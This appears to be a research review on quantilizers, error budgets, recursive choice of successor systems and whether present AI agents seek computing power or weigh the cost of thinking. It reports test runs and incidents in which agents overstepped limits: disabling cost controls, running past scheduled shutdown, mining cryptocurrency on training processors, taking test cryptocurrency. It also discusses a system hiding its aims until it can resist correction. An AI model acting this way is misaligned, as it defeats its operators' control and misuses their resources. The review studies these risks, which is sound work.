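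Wang and colleagues propose testing how far a batch of corrections moves a system after each change to it, and reserving some of the system's capacity for future corrections. They illustrate the mechanism with a small synthetic study and don't claim to have shown it in deployed systems. With a soft agent, people could use the tests to check whether they can still restore distrust that the agent has wrongly lost.

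### When familiar actions gain new effects

An error budget can also fail while the agent's beliefs about its goal stay the same. Designers measure the error over the base policy's actions, and self-improvement changes what those actions do. Suppose the base policy writes a program in 20% of its decisions, and the proxy overrates these programs by 0.01 on average. This uses 0.002 of a 0.005 budget. The agent then becomes much better at programming, and one program in ten can now run unsupervised with results that the proxy overrates by 5. These programs add 0.1 to the average error, which is twenty times the budget.

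A 0.1-quantilizer now risks losing 1 per decision instead of 0.05. Staying close to the base policy doesn't help, because writing a program was never unusual under the base policy. Even an agent that copied the base policy exactly would lose 0.1 per decision.

Describing actions in more detail solves this problem but creates another. If the base policy is defined over the text of each program, and comes from people who couldn't have written the new ones, the new programs are extremely rare under it. The agent then stays safe because it hardly ever writes them, which leaves its new ability unused. Designers therefore have to choose a level of detail at which the agent can improve but dangerous improvements are still unusual under the base policy, and the theory of quantilizers has no method for choosing it.

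*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, also by Wang, Dorchen and Jin, calls the conflict behind its limit on capacity the utility-learning tension. In one example, a learner separates two classes of points with a polynomial, a sum of powers of x, and adds another power whenever that raises its utility. Each addition looks like an improvement, but without a ceiling on the number of powers, the family of curves it can reach grows without limit and the learning guarantees are lost.

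The proposed safeguard lets the agent adopt a change only if its error on separate validation data falls by a set margin, after allowing for measurement error, and its capacity stays under a ceiling fixed by the amount of data. With high probability, each adopted change then lowers the true error by at least the margin. So if the error starts at 0.40, the lowest attainable error is 0.30 and the margin is 0.01, the agent can adopt at most ten changes. In an experiment, a learner with the ceiling ended with a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for one without it.

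Designers could build similar gates for a distrustful agent by remeasuring the error budget after every gain in ability and refusing the gain if the budget no longer holds. But the guarantees for the two gates assume that the data come from one unchanging source. After a gain in ability, the same actions have different consequences, so the old measurements no longer apply. To get new ones, designers would have to run the base policy with the new ability, which brings back the problem of testing a base policy without suffering the harm.

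Buying processors threatens the budget less than learning new skills does. The paper shows that moving a learner from one general-purpose computer to another changes how long it takes to learn, but changes how much data it needs by at most a constant factor. Extra computing power undermines the guarantee only when the agent uses it to run larger models or to do things it could not do before.

### Guarantees that multiply

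Even a correct and unchanging budget limits the damage only for the choice it covers. A quantilizer can raise the probability of each choice by some factor, and over a series of choices these factors multiply. Suppose that building a hard optimiser takes ten ordinary-looking steps, and the base policy takes each with probability 0.1 once it has taken the ones before. The base policy then completes the series once in ten billion attempts on average. A 0.1-quantilizer completes it every time if each step ranks highest when the quantilizer reaches it.

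If the agent divides the allowance evenly over ten steps and keeps the factor for the whole series at ten, it can raise the probability of each step by a factor of only 1.26, which means choosing from the top 79%. With a hundred steps, it has to choose from the top 98% each time, so it behaves almost exactly like the base policy.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) gives a better way to share it out. A finite MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of a series of decisions. It has finitely many states and actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Kosoy assumes that the true reward is the known reward minus an unknown penalty, and that the agent chooses one policy for the whole process.

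If the penalty depends only on the state and the action, the base policy's total penalty is at most ε, and the agent never takes any action in any state more than k times as often as the base policy does, then the agent can lose at most k times ε. In the ten-step example, the base policy almost never reaches the state in which the optimiser exists. An agent that always reached it would do so ten billion times as often, so a distrustful agent avoids it. In a series of ten unrelated choices, however, the agent can make its favourite option ten times as likely each time, and k is still only ten.

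The best policy can ignore how the agent reached its present state, and it can use the same rule at every step if the agent discounts the future at a constant rate. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows that a computer can find this policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

This makes soft choice practical over a long series of steps, as long as each harm comes from a single step. If harm comes from a combination of steps, the state has to record that combination. Ten choices among ten options have ten billion possible combinations, so a method whose work grows with the number of states loses its advantage. The model also takes the probabilities of the next state as given, but an agent that improves itself changes them. Quantilal control therefore handles repeated choices but not new abilities.

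### Soft choice of successors

Demski proposed recursive quantilization in 2018 for cases where nobody knows which base policy is safe. The agent has to learn one, but that learning is itself a search that may exploit errors. The agent therefore quantilizes the search too, which requires another base policy, and so on. *Recursive Quantilizers II* gives a revised version that uses question-answering systems. These systems can also propose a value function for judging other such systems and a safe probability distribution over them. People supply the first value function and distribution, and a quantilizer uses them to choose systems. In the next round, one of the chosen systems supplies the value function and another supplies the distribution. This repeats until another round would change nothing.

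Each successor comes from a soft choice, and no system judges itself. Human corrections always enter in the first round, so people keep some influence over the final result, however cleverly later systems reinterpret their words.

Demski doubts that the guarantee survives repeated quantilization. If the base policy has a probability c of causing a catastrophe, one round of quantilization raises it to at most c/q. When c is one in a million and q is 0.1, the limit after one round is one in 100,000. After six rounds the limit is 1, which any probability satisfies.

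The limit would hold up better if each round made the systems better at recognising catastrophes. If the first round carried a risk of one in 100,000 and every later round carried half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below two in 100,000 however many rounds followed. Demski considers this possible but doesn't see how to show that the improvement would be large enough. The earlier systems also have to estimate the risk, and one bad estimate could itself be a catastrophe.

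Because a quantilizer chooses at random, it may also pick a system with a poor value function, which then helps to choose the next system and passes the error on. Many value systems are coherent and would keep reproducing themselves, but people want only a few of them. Suppose that one system in a billion is capable and has good values, while one in a million is capable but has badly mistaken values. To find the good ones by quantilizing, q would have to be about one in a billion. The bound c/q on the probability of picking a bad system would then be 1,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

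One repair is to draw successors only from systems close to the present one, so that designers need only assume that catastrophic changes are rare nearby. But closeness is hard to define. A system may give the same answers as its predecessor to every question except one about how to judge its own successors, and that difference may matter more than all the other answers. Designers could also compare the successors' answers, and those of later generations, but each extra generation makes it harder to draw a nearby system. Demski also suggests stopping unless the next system is better in several respects at once, including a much lower risk of catastrophe. Still, Demski came to suspect that quantilizers are the wrong starting point.

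*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) is more restrictive. Its architecture keeps the base model frozen and lets the agent change only a small add-on and the software around the model. Each change has to pass a gate, and all changes draw on one fixed error budget. In statistics of this kind, the budget limits the chance of ever admitting a bad change, not the gap between the proxy and the true value. Sharing one budget stops the risk from building up. If each change carried an independent 5% risk of a wrong decision, the chance of at least one would be 40% after ten changes and 92% after fifty. If the first change may instead use 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, halving each time, the total never exceeds 5%. The gates can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces, which reduces the danger from new abilities but also limits how far the agent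 can improve.

In a comment on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, one reader proposed widening the limits gradually. The system would return to a safe default policy whenever it left a list of approved situations, and people would extend the list over time. They wouldn't need a method that works at every level of ability, as long as they could notice and correct each failure before going further. Demski was less willing to rely on this, because a system only slightly more capable than any person, with slightly wrong values, could gain a great deal of influence by ordinary means such as writing, and people might misjudge how capable it was. The two disagree partly about whether people would notice failures in time to correct them. The commenter accepts that the gradual approach would fail with a system that hid its aims until it was strong enough to resist correction.

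## Do present AI systems behave this way?

The agents in the theory can change how softly they choose. Most AI agents now in use run on language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on large amounts of it. A language model normally can't change how softly it chooses, because its designers and the people who run it control the settings.

### Who sets the temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software running it draws one. Designers who train a model with a reward often add a KL penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model, and they choose the size of the penalty. The penalty affects the model's parameters during training, but the finished model doesn't calculate it when answering a question, so it has no penalty to reduce.

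The operator, who runs the finished model, chooses a separate number called the sampling temperature, T. If the model gives a token probability p, the software draws that token with probability proportional to p^(1/T). At T = 1 the software follows the model's own probabilities, and as T approaches 0 the chance of drawing the most likely token approaches 1. This is the exponential rule with the model as the base policy, ln p as the score and β = 1/T − 1. The score depends only on the probability the model already gave the token, so lowering T makes the output more predictable but doesn't make the agent search harder for a way to do its task.

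Even operators can't always choose a model's temperature. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran six open models at temperature 0 but had to run OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1, because 0 wasn't available.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, also have a setting for how much of this text to produce. In the service that *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) analyses, the provider sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning, and the user pays and may adjust the amount. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) studies Anthropic's Sonnet 5, whose buyers can set effort and thinking separately in each request. The defaults are high effort and "adaptive" thinking, in which the model varies how long it reasons. Such a model partly controls how much computation it uses, but the buyer pays for it, whereas in the theory the agent that decides how much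 to think also bears the cost.

### Best-of-n sampling

More computation still makes a system choose less softly, whoever buys it. The simplest way to use the extra computation is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers, a proxy scores them, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one.

To see how far this moves the system from its base policy, suppose that no two answers have the same score. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the model's possible answers that it beats. An answer wins if the other n − 1 all rank below it, which has probability u^(n−1), and it could be any of the n draws. Best-of-n therefore makes the answer n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers. Since ln u averages −1/n for the winners, the result is

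KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives about 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 4.5 nats at n = 256. When some answers tie, the true divergence is smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows examples in which the exact divergence levels off while the formula keeps rising. The same happens with the two plans, where the rare plan has base probability 0.01:

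| Answers drawn (n) | Probability of the rare plan | β that gives the same probability | Exact KL, in nats | Bound, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.8 | 0.27 | 1.84 |
| 256 | 92% | 7.1 | 3.98 | 4.55 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 14.6 | 4.60 | 5.91 |

The model's parameters and sampling temperature are the same in every row. Only the amount of computation changes, and more computation has the effect of a higher β.

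Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. With an error budget of 0.005, the average loss from a bad proxy is therefore at most 0.08 at n = 16. At n = 256 the limit is 1.28, which gives no protection if scores run from 0 to 1.

Operators often have good reason to pay for more computation anyway. The UK government's AI Security Institute says an agent can use it for one longer attempt or several parallel ones. The institute tested agents on seven benchmarks with different computing budgets. Performance rose with the budget, and newer models gained more, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. However, in the trading experiments of *The Price of Thought* (2026), which covered 32,352 tasks, more reasoning effort changed which assets the models picked but didn't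 steadily raise returns after costs. Longer reasoning may make a model more confident without giving it any new information.

### Do agents go after computing power?

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence. It tested ten language models on seven small jobs on an isolated computer, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. Several shortcuts gained computing power or running time, such as submitting a job to a cluster of processors through an account with a larger quota, disabling the cost controls that were about to stop a training run, or keeping a computer running past its scheduled shutdown.

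The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. Only 13 of the 86 came from the four jobs that include the cluster and the training run.

Each job came in eight versions, and comparing them helps to explain why the models took the shortcut. When the rules forbade the shortcut and the approved procedure worked, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the approved procedure could not succeed, they took it in 37 of 210. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, they took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the job and about 0.5% if it was useless. So the models showed little sign of gathering resources for their own sake or for later use, and mostly took the shortcut to finish the current job.

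In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs in which the approved procedure could not succeed. The rate fell to 4 of 18 with a reminder of the policy, a more specific rule, or an approved way to report being stuck. A general preference for more computation would be an odd explanation for behaviour that became so much less common when the agent could report being stuck.

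These results are weak evidence against the theory, however, because the jobs were short. The theory predicts a low rate of resource-seeking in short jobs, since an agent with few decisions ahead shouldn't spend much on computing power even if it pays for its own thinking.

### Reported incidents

Incidents outside such tests are harder to interpret, because reports of them usually don't include the number of runs in which nothing happened. The best-known early case is from 2024, when Sakana AI, a Japanese company, reported on its AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs machine-learning experiments. When some experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. It did seek more running time, but the need to finish the experiments is enough to explain that, and a programmer in a hurry might do the same.

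While a laboratory associated with the Chinese company Alibaba was developing an agent called ROME, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic. The researchers found that the agent had used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt asked for this and the task did not require it, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. The developers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, in a passage that Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* quotes.

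ROME's behaviour is poor evidence of a demand for computation, and a quirk of training explains it at least as well. ROME took processors away from its own training, whereas an agent that wanted to think harder would have kept them for its own work. Money from mining could buy more computing power later, but nothing in these accounts suggests that ROME planned to do so.

*An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (Dent, October 2026) describes an agent that took test cryptocurrency because it needed it for its assignment. This resembles the shortcuts in the controlled tests, and the task explains it here too.

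### Do agents respond to the price of thinking?

The theory's central prediction is that an agent that chooses softly because thinking is costly should buy more thinking when the price falls. No published experiment appears to vary the price of an agent's own thinking over a range and measure how much it buys. Several come close, and they suggest that present agents barely respond to the price.

Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* reports tests in which agents fixed software problems with a budget of 50,000 tokens, including reasoning tokens. (Ramp sells spending controls, so it has an interest in the result.) A counter in the prompt showed how much of the budget remained. In over 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned it. Ramp Labs then lowered the agents' grades as they used more tokens, in effect penalising thinking, and saw no change. It also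 gave the agents a tool for requesting more tokens, but they never used it in over 5,000 turns.

The agent did accept more tokens when the software stopped it at the limit and made it choose. GPT-5.4 chose to continue 97% of the time when continuing was the default and 79% of the time when the wording was neutral. Stopping meant failing the task, so the interrupted agent, which pursues only its score until its time runs out, would also choose to continue. But if it understood its situation, it would have asked for more tokens as well.

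Agents may not know how much computing power they use. *Your agents are not time aware* had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, predict how long their work would take and afterwards estimate how long it had taken. It concluded that the agents are not aware of time.

Agents respond somewhat better to the price of tools. Wu, Lee and colleagues gave models 500 questions and a notional budget of $10,000 for web searches, and varied the price of a search from $0 to $10,000. Most models searched less as the price rose, as the theory would predict, but they went over budget. The budget covered 200 searches at $50 each, and two of the models often overspent even at higher prices. When the prompt left the models to work out how many searches they could still afford, none of them kept its searching under control.

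A larger budget doesn't necessarily lead to more spending. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) charged agents 18 units for a simple search and 260 for a research tool that carries out a long search by itself. Of the 304 tasks, 115 required the research tool, but GPT-5.4 used it on none of them. When its budget was raised from less than the tool's price to more than enough, its use of the tool rose from 0% to only about 3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, overspent on 99% of the questions that a cheap search could have answered.

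Part of the problem is that a model has to know how much further computation would help before it can decide how much to use. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) penalises each search for information by multiplying the reward by a factor below 1. If the factor is 0.9 and a model would be right 80% of the time after a search, it should search only when its chance of being right without one is below 72%. Models were bad at deciding when to search, even after training with the penalty included in the reward. On one set of questions, their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Correcting the confidence figures reduced the gap to 3 points, and models that received the corrected figures made better decisions.

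Ramp Labs found the same with six models that had to decide whether another agent should get more tokens. The models were right 49% to 67% of the time when they weren't told the probability of success, and every time when they were told the exact probability. Present models can do the theory's arithmetic, but they seem to lack the estimates it requires.

### A test that would tell the two kinds of softness apart

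Experimenters could adapt the set-up in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), in which an agent divides a fixed computing budget among workers, which are separate calls to a language model or separate agents. The agent gets a notice after each tenth of the budget it uses, and an instruction to finish when nine tenths are gone. To test the theory, experimenters would remove the cap, deduct points from the agent's score for each worker, and vary the size of the deduction. They would also vary the error budget of the proxy that picks the best answer, and tell the agent what that error budget is.

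With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one draw per worker, the two kinds of agent should buy:

| Price per worker | Error budget | Workers, if the agent only minds the price | Workers, if it also distrusts the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.00005 | 0.005 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 100 | 71 |

Varying the price alone would not be enough, because an agent that ignored prices, as Ramp Labs' agents did, would look distrustful. The last row separates these cases, since a better proxy makes a distrustful agent buy seven times as many workers but has no effect on an agent that ignores both numbers. Experimenters would also have to give the agent reliable estimates of what another worker would add, or the experiment would measure its ignorance instead.

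They could also offer the agent the investment itself, a permanent hundredfold price cut for a fee of 5. With 80 decisions ahead, an agent that holds back only because of the price would recover the fee, so it should accept. An agent that also distrusts its proxy should decline, because it would not recover the fee.
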